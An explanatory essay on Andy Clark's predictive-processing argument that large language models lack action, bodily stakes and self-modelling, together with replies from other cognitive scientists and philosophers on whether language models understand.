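# Andy Clark on what large language models lack compared with predictive brains

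## How brains and language models each learn by prediction

Andy Clark is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. He became famous for proposing, with David Chalmers in 1998, that a notebook can count as part of a person's mind. He is now a leading advocate of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself.

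Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by predicting, in their case the next piece of a text. Clark starts his comparison with this similarity, but he thinks the models lack action, bodily stakes and self-modelling. Judging his comparison requires some understanding of how each kind of prediction works.

### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing, much of the signalling in perception runs from the brain towards the senses. Most people would probably describe the reverse, with the eyes sending in a picture and the brain working out what it shows. In this theory, the brain has a generative model, which is learned knowledge of how some kind of data arises, good enough to predict or produce new examples of it. Here the data are sensations, and the knowledge concerns whatever in the world or the body causes them. The higher levels of the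 brain use this model to predict the activity of the levels below, and so on down to the sense organs. Much of this prediction concerns the present moment rather than the future.

The signal that travels upward is mostly prediction error, the difference between what the system predicted and what it received. Errors prompt a revised guess, which produces new predictions, and the cycle continues until little error remains. In a series of blog posts on his book *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark gives the example of seeing a steaming coffee cup on a desk. On this account, the experience of the cup reflects the guess that best reduces the visual errors. When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him in 2023, Clark described a case where the first guess fails. Someone wakes in a hotel expecting their own bedroom, turns their head, and gets none of the sensations that the bedroom would produce. The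 errors then drive the brain to a better guess.

Precision is the weight a system gives to a prediction error, based on how reliable it takes the signal to be. Clark (2013), in *The many faces of precision*, compares it to a volume control. The more weight an error has, the more it changes the guess, and errors with very low weight have little or no influence. In another of the blog posts, *Expecting Ourselves*, he uses precision to explain why people can see faces in clouds at will. The brain turns down some of the errors coming from the eyes, so little contradicts its prediction of a face.

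Clark writes that it is still undecided whether prediction runs through the whole brain or is one of many tricks it uses. He told Carroll that well-predicted inputs cause less neural activity than other inputs, and that the brain's downward wiring seems to outnumber its upward wiring by at least four to one. Certain illusions also fit the idea that the brain predicts its inputs. The hollow inside of a mask, lit from behind, looks like an ordinary face pointing outward, presumably because people have almost never seen a face that curves inward. This evidence is suggestive, though a brain could have a lot of downward wiring for other reasons. Clark also allows, in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, that parts of the cortex may sometimes run straight from input to response.

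Inman Harvey, commenting on Clark's posts, questioned what makes any of this prediction. He asked for a test that would tell whether a thermostat predicts anything, or whether a sunflower does when it turns overnight to where the sun will rise. He suspected that words like "error" assume a small observer inside the system who understands what is happening. Clark replied that "error" describes the job a signal does within a system. Engineers at a nuclear plant label some signals as departures from the plant's predicted state, and the label can be right without any component understanding anything. He granted that the signal alone doesn't settle whether it is an error. Language models don't raise this difficulty, at least during training, because their engineers specified in advance what counts as a prediction and what counts as an error, whereas applying those labels to the brain is part of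 the hypothesis.

### Two ways to remove an error

A system that has predicted wrongly can revise the prediction to fit the world, or it can change the world to fit the prediction. Clark identifies the first with perception and the second with action. Active inference is the extension of predictive processing that includes the second. A simplified formula covers both:

error cost = ½ × precision × (sensed − predicted)²

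Suppose the brain predicts that a hand is at position 10 on a scale, the senses indicate 6, and the precision is 2. The weighted error is ½ × 2 × (6 − 10)², or 16. The brain can reduce this error to zero through perception, by changing the prediction to 6, or through action, by moving the hand to 10 so that the senses also indicate 10. If the precision were 0.5, the same mismatch would produce a weighted error of only 4, and the brain would be under less pressure to do either.

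The simplified formula doesn't explain why a brain would move the hand rather than accept where it is. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) derive a fuller version, with a second squared term for how far the brain's current estimate is from what it expected beforehand. If the sensory precision stays at 2 and the prior expectation that the hand is at 10 has a precision of 1, the best estimate is 7.33, which gives the formula a value of 5.33. If the expectation has a precision of 8 instead, the best estimate stays close to the expectation, at 9.2, and the formula's value is 12.8. Revising the estimate can't lower that value further, but moving the hand to 10 reduces it to zero. A sufficiently precise expectation therefore works as a goal. Buckley and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that such expectations in effect encode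 the organism's desires.

Clark gives the example of reaching for a can of Coke. The brain predicts the proprioceptive sensations (the body's internal sense of where its limbs are) that the arm would produce if it were already reaching. Because the arm is still at rest, errors arise, and moving the arm removes them. The prediction therefore serves as the motor command. The usual proposal is that simple reflex arcs turn the prediction into muscle movement, and *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) builds this mechanism into a simulated agent.

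Oddly, the brain has to predict a movement that isn't happening. Some researchers say it must lie to itself. Clark prefers to call this "targeted disattention", in which the brain gives less weight to the evidence that the arm is still, much as an athlete focuses on how a movement should feel. He thinks the mathematics is the same under either description.

Clark also needs precision to explain why imagining a reach doesn't move the arm, if the brain causes a reach by predicting it. In the 2013 paper, he follows the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues in proposing that the brain mutes certain proprioceptive errors while it imagines. The rest of the generative model can then simulate the reach and its likely results without any movement. For a real reach, those errors need a high weight. This fits a little awkwardly with disattention, because the two accounts seem to require the brain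 to weight different parts of the same bodily signal in opposite directions.

Friston's free-energy principle is a more ambitious idea behind active inference. It holds that any organism that persists must stay within the limited range of states typical of its kind, as a fish stays in water, and must therefore avoid sensations that would be improbable in those states. An organism can't calculate that improbability directly, so it minimises free energy, a stand-in that it can calculate. Under suitable assumptions, free energy amounts to prediction error weighted by precision. Clark calls this the "high road" to the theory. He takes a low road, starting from the evidence about perception and movement, and someone who doubts Friston's claims about life in general can still accept his argument.

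An old objection is that a brain bent on minimising prediction error should lead its owner into a dark, silent room and stay there. Clark replied to Carroll that the brain also predicts the state of its own body, including adequate supplies of water and glucose, and that staying in the room would soon violate those predictions. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-authored, gives the example of body temperature. The expectation of about 37°C is more or less hardwired, so a cold person shivers or asks for a blanket rather than coming to expect a lower temperature.

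That explains why people don't starve in dark rooms, but not why they also leave boring rooms with plenty of food. Di Paolo and colleagues explain this by arguing that resolving errors faster than expected feels good, so people look for situations with a manageable number of errors, as a Sudoku fan picks puzzles that are neither too easy nor too hard.

The reply seems adequate, but much of the explanation now depends on which expectations an organism cannot give up, and the rule "minimise error" doesn't specify them. Di Paolo and colleagues attribute these expectations to the organism's evolutionary and developmental history.

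### Next-token prediction

Clark was using word prediction to explain brains years before ChatGPT existed. He wrote in the *Surfing Uncertainty* posts that knowing some grammar helps in guessing the next word of a sentence, and that machine learning on large bodies of text had already shown that a system can learn a surprising amount of grammar by repeatedly trying to predict the next word.

Language models take this a very long way. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to assign high probability to whichever token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. Training then looks up the token that really does come next in the text and computes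 a loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log p(next token)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is about 0.51 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.6, about 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and zero if it was 1. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each of the network's weights, its adjustable connection strengths, affected the loss, and training changes them all slightly to reduce it.

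The training text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and there is an enormous amount of it. Dolma, an openly available training collection, holds three trillion tokens. A model can lower its loss by learning much more than grammar. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, it can learn some arithmetic by completing "The square root of 4 is" and a fact about Virginia Woolf by predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

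During this stage, the model's guess does not affect its next input, which matters for the comparison with brains. Each step starts from the true text, whatever the model predicted before, an arrangement that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. When the trained model later writes something, each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

Calling a language model a "next-token predictor" also leaves out some of what it learns, because next-token prediction on bulk text is just the first stage of training. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. Current models can also use tools, such as search engines and office software, and reinforcement learning can make them better at it. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token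 Prediction*, trained a model in simulated versions of two workplace programs, Jira and Confluence, with a reward that depended entirely on the commands it issued. When creating a Confluence page, the trained model earned an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.35 for a model working from a prompt alone.

### The shared measure and the different purpose

The two error measures are nearly the same. Buckley and colleagues define the "surprisal" of a sensation as −ln p, where p is the probability of that sensation. A language model's loss is the same expression with a token in place of the sensation. If the possible sensations form a bell curve around the predicted value, −ln p equals ½ × precision × (sensed − predicted)², plus a term that doesn't depend on how far off the prediction was. The hand's 16 and the token's 0.51 both measure how improbable the sensation or token was under the system's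 own model.

Precision also has a rough counterpart in language models. A narrow bell curve expresses confidence, as do token probabilities concentrated on one word, and in both cases a confident mistake incurs a larger penalty than a hesitant one. Di Paolo and colleagues see a "principled similarity" between the generative architectures of language models and of active-inference agents, and the mathematics supports this claim.

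Brains and language models use their prediction errors on different schedules. In predictive processing, the same errors revise the brain's current guess within moments and retrain its generative model more slowly, and both processes continue throughout life. A language model's weights change during training, but a user's later prompt changes the network's activity and leaves its weights unchanged.

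Clark emphasizes differences in what each system predicts and what the prediction is for. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) describes ChatGPT as having learned to predict text, whereas a brain has learned to predict sensations from its own sense organs as it chooses actions that help the animal survive. Much of what the brain predicts is therefore how its own movements will change what it senses next, such as how the arm will feel as it reaches for a can. The first stage of a language model's training has the narrower aim of achieving a low average loss on text that others wrote.

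## Clark's argument about what language models lack

In his January 2024 essay for TIME magazine, Clark grants that language models learn about the world and not just about words, even though they learn to predict text while brains learn to predict sensations. Words already describe how things look, taste and sound, so a system that learns the patterns in a huge library of text also learns a good deal about what the text describes.

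Because of this concession, Clark can't dismiss language models as systems that only shuffle words. He has to identify something that text leaves out, and his main answer is action.

### Action

Clark's argument relies heavily on what he calls the perception-action loop, the cycle of acting, sensing the result and adjusting. He gave Carroll the example of baseball fielders chasing a fly ball. They keep adjusting their run so that the ball seems to hang motionless in the sky, and they reach the right place without first calculating where it will land.

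Learning from text involves no such loop. It is passive learning, in which the model neither chooses nor causes the data it learns from. Text contains many descriptions of actions and their results, which Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail". A model may have processed the sentence "Andy trod on his cat's tail" along with an account of what the cat did next. But it can't act on the world and use the outcome to test and improve what it has learned. Clark compares it to a person who has the results of every past experiment but can't run a new one.

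Clark argues that acting helps a learner separate causes from correlations. For example, he usually sees his cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other, whereas stepping on the cat's tail causes it to wail.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose Clark is at home half the time, where the furniture is always in view and he sees the cat on 90% of occasions. Elsewhere there is no furniture in view, and he sees the cat on 10% of occasions. Anyone who only watches will find that furniture predicts the cat very well:

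chance of seeing the cat when furniture is in view = 90%

chance of seeing the cat when no furniture is in view = 10%

An intervention means changing one thing deliberately to see what else changes, as opposed to observing what occurs together. Suppose Clark now tosses a coin wherever he happens to be. If it lands heads, helpers carry furniture into view, and if it lands tails, they keep all furniture out of view. Half of the heads will come up at home and half elsewhere, so:

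chance of seeing the cat after a toss of heads = (½ × 90%) + (½ × 10%) = 50%

The calculation for tails is the same and also gives 50%, so the furniture makes no difference to the cat. The furniture predicted the cat only because being at home made both more likely.

Treading on the tail gives a different result. Suppose the cat wails 95% of the times someone treads on its tail and 1% of the time otherwise. If a coin toss decided when to tread, the wail would still follow 95% of the time. Someone who only watches sees two strong correlations and can't tell from the percentages that just one is causal. Even carefully recording Clark's location wouldn't help in this example, because furniture and home always occur together in the record, so the observer can't tell which of them matters.

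Di Paolo and colleagues mention a related failure in machine learning. A system that recognises cats in one collection of pictures may fail to recognise them in another if, for example, it has learned to recognise living rooms instead.

The example is about as favourable to Clark as possible, though, because the watcher's record contains no interventions, and written records often do. If somebody writes that they moved out all the furniture and the cat still turned up for dinner, a reader learns what the experiment would have shown. Clark's comparison with a library of past experiments allows for this. A passive reader still can't run a new experiment or repeat one whose report looks doubtful, but this is a much smaller limitation than being unable to learn about causes.

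Clark suspects that the lack of action has a deeper consequence for grounding, the connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. He writes that biological minds plausibly anchor their knowledge to the world only by poking, prodding and intervening. On his account, people who have learned this way can later truly understand a sentence about a cat that scratched the person who trod on its tail. He also discussed the limits of "passive AI" in *Generating meaning*, a 2024 paper with Giovanni Pezzulo and others.

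There is some evidence that human infants learn like this. Di Paolo and colleagues describe research on three-month-olds, who are poor at grabbing objects and don't yet understand other people's goal-directed actions. When researchers gave them Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys, the infants learned to recognise the same actions by an experimenter who wore something similar. Acting apparently taught them something about what they were watching, but recognising an action they had just performed is much simpler than understanding a sentence.

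Clark thinks AI systems can learn by acting on the world. He points out that algorithms in advertising and political campaigning already send out ads or posts and adjust their later behaviour according to how people respond. He thinks more powerful systems that worked this way would start to get closer to a human understanding of the world. His example also suggests that acting and adjusting to the results isn't enough for understanding, since few people would say an ad-placement algorithm understands much.

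### Bodily stakes and self-modelling

In Clark's view, even an AI system that acted on the world would lack what people get from having bodies. The bodily predictions that keep people from staying in a dark room also let them deal with shortages in advance. Clark gave Carroll an example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. People feel thirsty long before they are in danger, and a drink relieves the thirst at once, although the water has no physiological effect for about 20 minutes. Both the thirst and the relief are therefore predictions.

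These predictions matter to the organism's survival. A language model's predictions don't seem to have comparable stakes. Developers do discard models that predict badly, but a model predicting the next word of a recipe isn't predicting anything about its own survival.

Clark offered Carroll this difference as a partial explanation of why language models state falsehoods so confidently. A child who misjudges the edge of a path falls, strongly dislikes how it feels, and so learns that mistakes have consequences, whereas a system that only predicts the next word has no such experience to learn from. In the same answer, Clark said that ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes when a user asks it to write like a well-informed scientific expert. That request doesn't give the model a body or an action loop, so at least some of its errors must have another source.

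Self-modelling means representing oneself as a cause of events and as a holder of knowledge and beliefs. The TIME essay concentrates on knowledge and beliefs. Clark calls people "knowing knowers", who see themselves as having beliefs and have gradually built up art, science and technology to test and improve them. A scientist can publish a claim, others can challenge it, and an experiment may settle the disagreement. This connects self-modelling with action, because the ability to run experiments is much more useful to someone who realises that one of their beliefs might be wrong.

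Di Paolo and colleagues address the other part, representing oneself as a cause. They write that agents of the kind active inference describes model themselves as the cause of changes in their own sensations, and they think this starts before birth. A foetus that kicks when hungry may prompt its mother to eat, and after birth the infant cries and expects food. In a related point, Clark suggested to Carroll that people feel located in their bodies because that is where their action loop closes. He thinks they would feel the same if part of their brain sat on a nearby clifftop and communicated with the rest by radio. He adapts this scenario from a short story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

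An infant could presumably learn that its crying brings food without any idea what a belief is. Language models, by contrast, readily produce sentences about what they know and believe. Clark evidently doesn't count such sentences as self-modelling, but the essay offers no test for telling the two apart.

Clark leaves consciousness out of the comparison because he considers questions about it currently intractable. Even so, he sees a very large gap between human knowing and understanding and anything AI had achieved by then. He asks whether AI systems could acquire a survival instinct, protect their own hardware, form a community with a culture, or come to see themselves as having opinions. He writes that nothing in their situation at the time was pushing them that way, but that none of it is obviously ruled out.

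### Clark's statements on understanding

Clark's published remarks on whether language models understand anything don't all agree, at least on the surface. In April 2023, he told Carroll that he doubted AI tools of the current kind would ever achieve "true understanding", because they had no action loops to ground their grip on reality. He had just described how engineers build a scale model of a train engine and, by poking at it, get ideas they wouldn't get from imagining alone. He said disembodied AI has no use for this way of thinking. When Carroll asked whether that was the AI's fault or ours, Clark said it was ours, since people had designed these systems as tools.

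Carroll then asked what would happen if engineers put a language model into a robot and let it explore. Clark expected its thinking to change. He still wouldn't start with a language model, because he would rather a system learned the basics of causation, more as a child does, before taking in a vast amount of relatively shallow information about which words follow which. But he called this an empirical question, and allowed that a language model in a good enough robot might be like a baby with an enormous head start. His "ever" therefore applied to disembodied tools and left open what other kinds of AI might do.

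Later in the same interview, Clark suggested a less demanding condition for understanding, one that doesn't mention action. The system would have to apply a model of the world to its current sensory evidence. Clark said he didn't know what understanding would look like without such a model, but added that he was unsure of the answer. Nine months later, he wrote that text gives language models a real window onto the world. If it does, they might come fairly close to meeting this condition, with a prompt in place of the sensory evidence.

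In an October 2024 article, Di Paolo and colleagues, including Clark, decline to commit themselves on the cognitive status of language models. Yet they seem to take a position in the next sentence, where they write that current models "do not appear to implement characteristics of true understanding". They add that near-future models or robotic hybrids might be different, and that nobody can rule out understanding "in some sense" for disembodied systems. This is more cautious than what Clark said in 2023, but five people wrote the article, and its main subject is how schools should use language models, so they had little need to settle the matter.

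Di Paolo and colleagues also argue in the article that even if language models do turn out to understand, their understanding would still be based on embodied human experience, which people have recorded in text. It therefore wouldn't show that bodies are unimportant. This seems right, but it creates a problem for Clark, because if a system can inherit its grounding from people who acted, it doesn't have to act in order to understand.

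Clark's latest clear statement appears to be in a podcast episode, The Curious Advantage's *Andy Clark*, released on 30 April, almost certainly in 2025 (one of the hosts mentions Kieran Culkin's Oscar). He is firmer again here, saying that AI systems get only an "echo" of action and causation from their data. They may process a lot of film in which one person throws a ball and another catches it, but he thinks that really understanding the meaning of such a scene takes a generative model itself geared to intervention and action.

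He also told The Curious Advantage that robots were already learning by acting, but that nobody had yet combined this kind of knowledge with what AI systems get from huge passive datasets, and he wasn't sure that anyone should want to. He calls current systems "alien intelligences", and suggests that an AI that finds patterns in more data than any brain could handle may be a better partner for people than another intelligence like their own. Clark develops the theme of partnership in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published the following month, where he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

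*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), another paper from May 2025, complicates the description of language models as passive. It presents Digital Andy, a version of GPT-3.5 that answers questions with the help of a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. A separate app searches the store and passes relevant passages to the model. In one test, the model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app had found a paragraph that mentioned Lolo by name. The paper calls Digital Andy a passive recipient of information that the app collected, in contrast to newer, "agentic" language models, which start searches and call on other programs themselves.

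This is not good evidence that Clark has changed his mind. A footnote in the paper attributes the view about who starts the search to the lead author, Paul Smart, and says the authors don't all agree on its importance. Clark's contribution was to review and edit the paper and give feedback. Smart and colleagues also say it is far from clear that it is right to describe Digital Andy as having beliefs or knowledge. Still, a model that decides when to look something up chooses some of its own data, so "passive" fits it less well than it fits a model in the first stage of training.

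### Three claims in one argument

Clark argues that action helps a learner find causes, that action grounds meaning, and that survival makes things matter. He moves between these three claims quite freely, but any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

The claim about causes is the strongest, since the furniture example shows that intervening can settle a question that watching leaves open. But it is a claim about how learners acquire knowledge, and it does little to explain what it takes to understand a sentence. A medical student can learn from a textbook that smoking causes lung cancer without running a study. A simple program could press switches at random and find the one that turns on a lamp, but nobody would conclude that it knew what the word "lamp" means.

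The claim about survival is also separate from the claim about meaning. Bacteria have a lot at stake but don't understand sentences, so having something at stake isn't enough for understanding. It doesn't seem necessary for understanding each particular sentence either, because people understand statements about distant galaxies that make no difference to their survival. Clark could reply that anyone who understands such a statement first learned about the world as a vulnerable child with a body. That may be so, but the reply assumes that early bodily experience grounds later understanding, so it again relies mostly on the claim about meaning.

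That claim goes from "humans learn this way" to "understanding requires it", which is the step that most needs further support. In the TIME essay, Clark discusses only what biological minds do, but in the 2025 podcast he applies the requirement to AI systems as well. Evidence about infants can't justify this extension on its own, because the usual way humans acquire an ability may not be the only way. For example, most children learn their first language by ear, but deaf children who grow up with a sign language understand it just as fully.

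*Embodied Cognition*, an encyclopedia entry (Dove, 2021), describes the field's unifying idea as the view that the body, or its interactions with the environment, "constitute or contribute to" cognition. These are very different claims, and Clark would need different support for each. If action only contributes to understanding, as one of its causes, then something else might produce the same result, and Clark would have to show that text can't. His concession about the window makes this harder to show, as does the suggestion that models inherit their grounding from human experience. But researchers could test this claim by looking for things that active learners come to understand and readers never do.

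If action is part of what understanding is, then a model that has only processed text lacks understanding by definition, however well it answers questions. Clark would then need to argue for that definition, which other researchers don't take for granted. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, write that large language models appear to have some understanding of language. Clark hasn't clearly said whether action is part of understanding or contributes to it. When he writes that acting gives people a firm basis for their later understanding, he seems to mean that it contributes. But his statement in the podcast that understanding a scene takes a model geared to action sounds more like a claim about what understanding is.

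## How other cognitive scientists answer the argument

Few of the researchers who dispute parts of this argument were replying to Clark himself. The closest to a direct reply is *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), which discusses *Generating meaning*, a paper by Pezzulo, Clark, Friston and others that evidently circulated before its 2024 publication. According to that discussion, Pezzulo, Clark and their colleagues accept that generative AI and living organisms both rely on generative models, but argue that the two acquire and use them in fundamentally different ways. In their view, organisms learn by interacting purposefully with their surroundings, which gives them a core understanding and a sense that things matter, and their later knowledge builds on both.

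### Is passivity a difference of kind?

Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is mostly one of degree, because a language model's outputs already affect the world. Some of its text ends up on web pages or as input to other software. People carry out plans that a chatbot drew up, or think differently about a topic after asking it a question. Later training text will reflect some of these effects, so a model can in principle change what its successors learn from. But this feedback is slow. In 2023, developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly didn't influence the new one's training.

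Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways to close this gap, from the loosest feedback loop to the tightest. Developers could leave a model's published outputs in the next model's training text, fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or keep updating a single model from its own outputs and people's responses. They expect commercial pressure to push developers toward closing the gap, since models that adapt quickly and act independently are worth more. They also predict that such models would start changing the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more agent-like.

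They also make a prediction about self-awareness, that a model able to observe the results of its own actions should learn more about itself. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person work out which figure on the screens is them, but waving a hand would work far better. If this is right, closing the action loop would also supply some of the self-modelling that Clark finds missing.

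Clark could reply that affecting the world isn't enough for an action loop. A novel can change how thousands of people think without learning anything from it. A learner has to find out what its own actions caused. Leaving old outputs in the training text falls well short of this standard, because the new model can't reliably tell which pages its predecessor wrote. The model is like someone who has a full record of where the cat and the furniture were but doesn't know that anybody moved the furniture on purpose.

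A system that updated continuously would come much closer to what Clark wants, and he already allows that AI systems can learn by acting. He would presumably still say that such a system had no bodily stakes, since it could learn from every user's reply without ever feeling thirst. Kulveit and colleagues think the distinction may mostly disappear once feedback is fast enough, so they and Clark disagree about how much of it would remain.

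Active inference as a theory may not be able to settle this. After Friston gave an interview for the *AI and Agency* series on the philosophy blog Brains, the critic Wolfgang Stegemann commented that Friston presents the free-energy principle as a mathematical truth that no observation could refute, and leaves the testable claims to models of particular processes. If Stegemann's paraphrase is accurate, the evidence will have to come from how particular systems learn and behave.

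Pezzulo returned to the subject in July 2026, without Clark. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI systems with bodies learn in the opposite order from animals. Engineers often start a robot's control system from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, then attach images and movements to it. The robot usually explores for itself only briefly and late, if at all. Humans first learn how the world works by interacting with it, and attach words to that knowledge afterwards. For example, a child has handled things that break before learning the word "fragile".

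They support this with five examples from neuroscience:

- Cells in and around the hippocampus map an animal's position as it moves. In people, the same system seems to help with placing fictional characters on scales of competence and popularity.
- Some circuits identify the actions currently open to an animal, such as when a gazelle comes within a lion's reach.
- The brain estimates how much there is to learn from a situation, and explores more or less accordingly.
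- It also predicts what the body will need and prepares for it in advance.
- When an animal moves, a copy of the motor command lets its brain cancel out the sensations that the movement causes. This helps it to tell its own effects from other events.

Quite simple animals have the last of these abilities, so an animal can apparently represent itself as a cause without any concept of knowledge or belief. This supports treating the two parts of Clark's self-modelling separately.

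Some of this evidence is a problem for the view that knowledge of the world comes from acting in it. Pezzulo and colleagues report that the brain's mapping cells can show organised activity before an animal has navigated anywhere. In another experiment, researchers immobilised a nematode worm and recorded its neurons, whose activity still went through patterns that match crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Action seems to calibrate a model that already partly exists. Clark could say that evolution built this starting model from the successes and failures of ancestors who acted. But people who acted also wrote the text that language models learn from, so inheritance from earlier actors can't be what separates brains from language models.

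Pezzulo and colleagues say they don't know whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, or which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also allow that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. Their case that the order of learning differs is good, but their case that the order matters is much less certain. Clark's preference for teaching an AI system causation before words also assumes that the order matters, so it is similarly uncertain.

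### Does thinking need senses or a body?

David Chalmers, who proposed the notebook idea with Clark in 1998, disputes the more basic assumption that anything that thinks must at some point have been able to sense (*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, 2024). He counts the bodily senses as senses, and says his arguments work just as well if thinking is also assumed to require an ability to move.

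Chalmers's argument uses a being he calls a pure thinker, which thinks but has never had senses or mental images. He suggests starting with an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, and perhaps proves that there are infinitely many primes. People can apparently conceive of this system without contradiction, and Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't. He then looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools, the body or action. He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts but much less plausible for all thoughts. Vision may well be necessary for the concept of red, for example, but probably not for the concept of two. Even in their argument about the notebook, he and Clark assume that some thinking happens without outside tools, because they compare the notebook with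 ordinary memory.

Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could fully grasp redness, pain, or bodily actions such as walking and dancing. Adding language would considerably extend what it could think about. A system that received enough sentences about Barack Obama could think about him, much as people think about historical figures they know only from books, because the writers provide a causal connection to him. It would still have only a partial grasp of red, like someone who has read everything about colour in a black-and-white room.

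Chalmers includes cause among the concepts that a pure thinker could have. Applied to Clark's example of treading on a cat's tail, this suggests that a system with only text might refer to cats and grasp that one event caused the other, while understanding less than people do about what treading on something involves. Chalmers says that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do.

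Chalmers's argument is a serious objection to Clark if Clark means that action is part of what all understanding is. The possibility of pure thinkers matters much less if he means only that action helps a learner reach understanding, because a pure thinker could exist without having learned anything. Chalmers mentions the medieval philosopher Avicenna's floating man, whom God creates fully formed and who knows that he exists while sensing nothing. But a language model has to get its abilities from training. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think.

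Chalmers also anticipates the reply that human thought might turn out to have some hidden ingredient that requires sensing. Martians without it could then meet every ordinary condition for thinking and still, strictly speaking, only "schmink". Chalmers responds that schminking would be in many ways as good as thinking. The same point applies to understanding, and anyone who withholds that word from a system because it has never acted should be able to say what else the system lacks.

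Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, say that large language models are missing nearly everything that makes language what it is. They work in the enactive tradition, which studies minds as the activity of living bodies, and they think it is a mistake to treat a language as a complete thing that data could capture. People use language to manage shared activities, with tones of voice, gestures and pauses as well as words. They also constantly repair misunderstandings. Birhane and McGann cite research which found that someone asks a clarification question about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation.

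On this view, conversation is also precarious, because the people in it have something to lose. Birhane and McGann illustrate this with "algospeak", the substitute words that social media users invent to get past automatic filters, such as "unalive" for "dead". Algospeak depends on people who badly want to keep talking about a subject and a community with enough shared experience to guess what the new words mean. Birhane and McGann allow that a language model could swap words if prompted, but they doubt that a current model would do so on its own because it wanted to keep a conversation going, since it risks nothing when it produces text.

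This account connects stakes to meaning in a way that Clark's argument does not. The risk of losing a friend or a job through a badly chosen word has much more to do with language than a need for water does. But the account is a better explanation of why people speak than of how they understand. Like Clark's claim about survival, it doesn't easily explain how people understand sentences that nothing in their lives depends on.

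Clark should also reject their claim that a language model's text is fabrication even when it is accurate. They argue that the same process produces the true statements and the false ones, and they compare accurate output to a video game landscape that happens to resemble a real place. But coincidence is a poor explanation for answers that are right far more often than chance. And according to predictive processing, human perception also uses the same process when it is accurate, as in seeing a real face, and when it is mistaken, as in misreading a hollow mask.

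Some of their other evidence is out of date, including an April 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT lost track of the conversation. Better chatbots wouldn't change their conclusion, though. They accept that engineers might one day build an artificial agent that really uses language, but they say fluent text could never be the evidence for it.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements would continue even if everyone had the same information about language models. Chen and colleagues show how this happens with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates it:

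distance = ½ × g × time²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second program ignores air resistance and gets only 76% right. Two scientists can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands falling objects better. One says the table does, because it scores higher. The other prefers the equation, because it captures how time and distance are related.

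The scientist who prefers the equation holds a model-based account, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how things work. On this account, even very good test results are only indirect evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what the system can do. The score on one test still needn't decide the matter, because many people with this view care most about new cases. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5, it gives no answer for 2.5, whereas the equation gives about 30.6 metres.

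Chen and colleagues add two requirements that people sometimes attach to either account. One is that the system's knowledge must have come from a suitable connection with the thing it understands. The other is that the system must have conscious experience.

Even if everyone agrees that a language model has learned from text to represent the link between treading on a cat's tail and the cat wailing, and to answer new questions about cats correctly, they can still disagree about whether it understands the link. It does on both the model-based and the ability-based accounts. Someone who also requires the system to have touched or moved things itself will say it doesn't, and further tests of the model won't change that. Chalmers thinks the model is connected to cats closely enough, through the people who wrote the text, to refer to them. Birhane and McGann require participation in a shared life.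 Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about what counts as language and understanding, though they also make a factual prediction when they doubt that models would invent algospeak unprompted.

The dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and Clark's side is more factual, since engineers can speed up the feedback and see what changes. The dispute over the order of learning is too, since researchers could train similar robots in both orders. Clark's own remarks fit several accounts. His point about telling causes from correlations concerns an ability, his call in the 2025 podcast for a generative model geared to action concerns a system's internal workings, and his argument about how people ground their knowledge concerns a system's history. A language model could easily meet one of these requirements and fail another.

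The choice of definition can have practical consequences. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. People might agree on how well it performs but disagree on whether it understands anxiety, and therefore on whether anyone should use it.

### Does life matter?

Clark's comparison does not cover whether AI systems could be conscious, which matters to anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience. His Sussex colleague Anil Seth addresses this question using much of the same theory. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth says that current AI is arguably already intelligent in some ways, but he doubts that it is conscious. Someone could agree with him and still believe that language models understand what they process.

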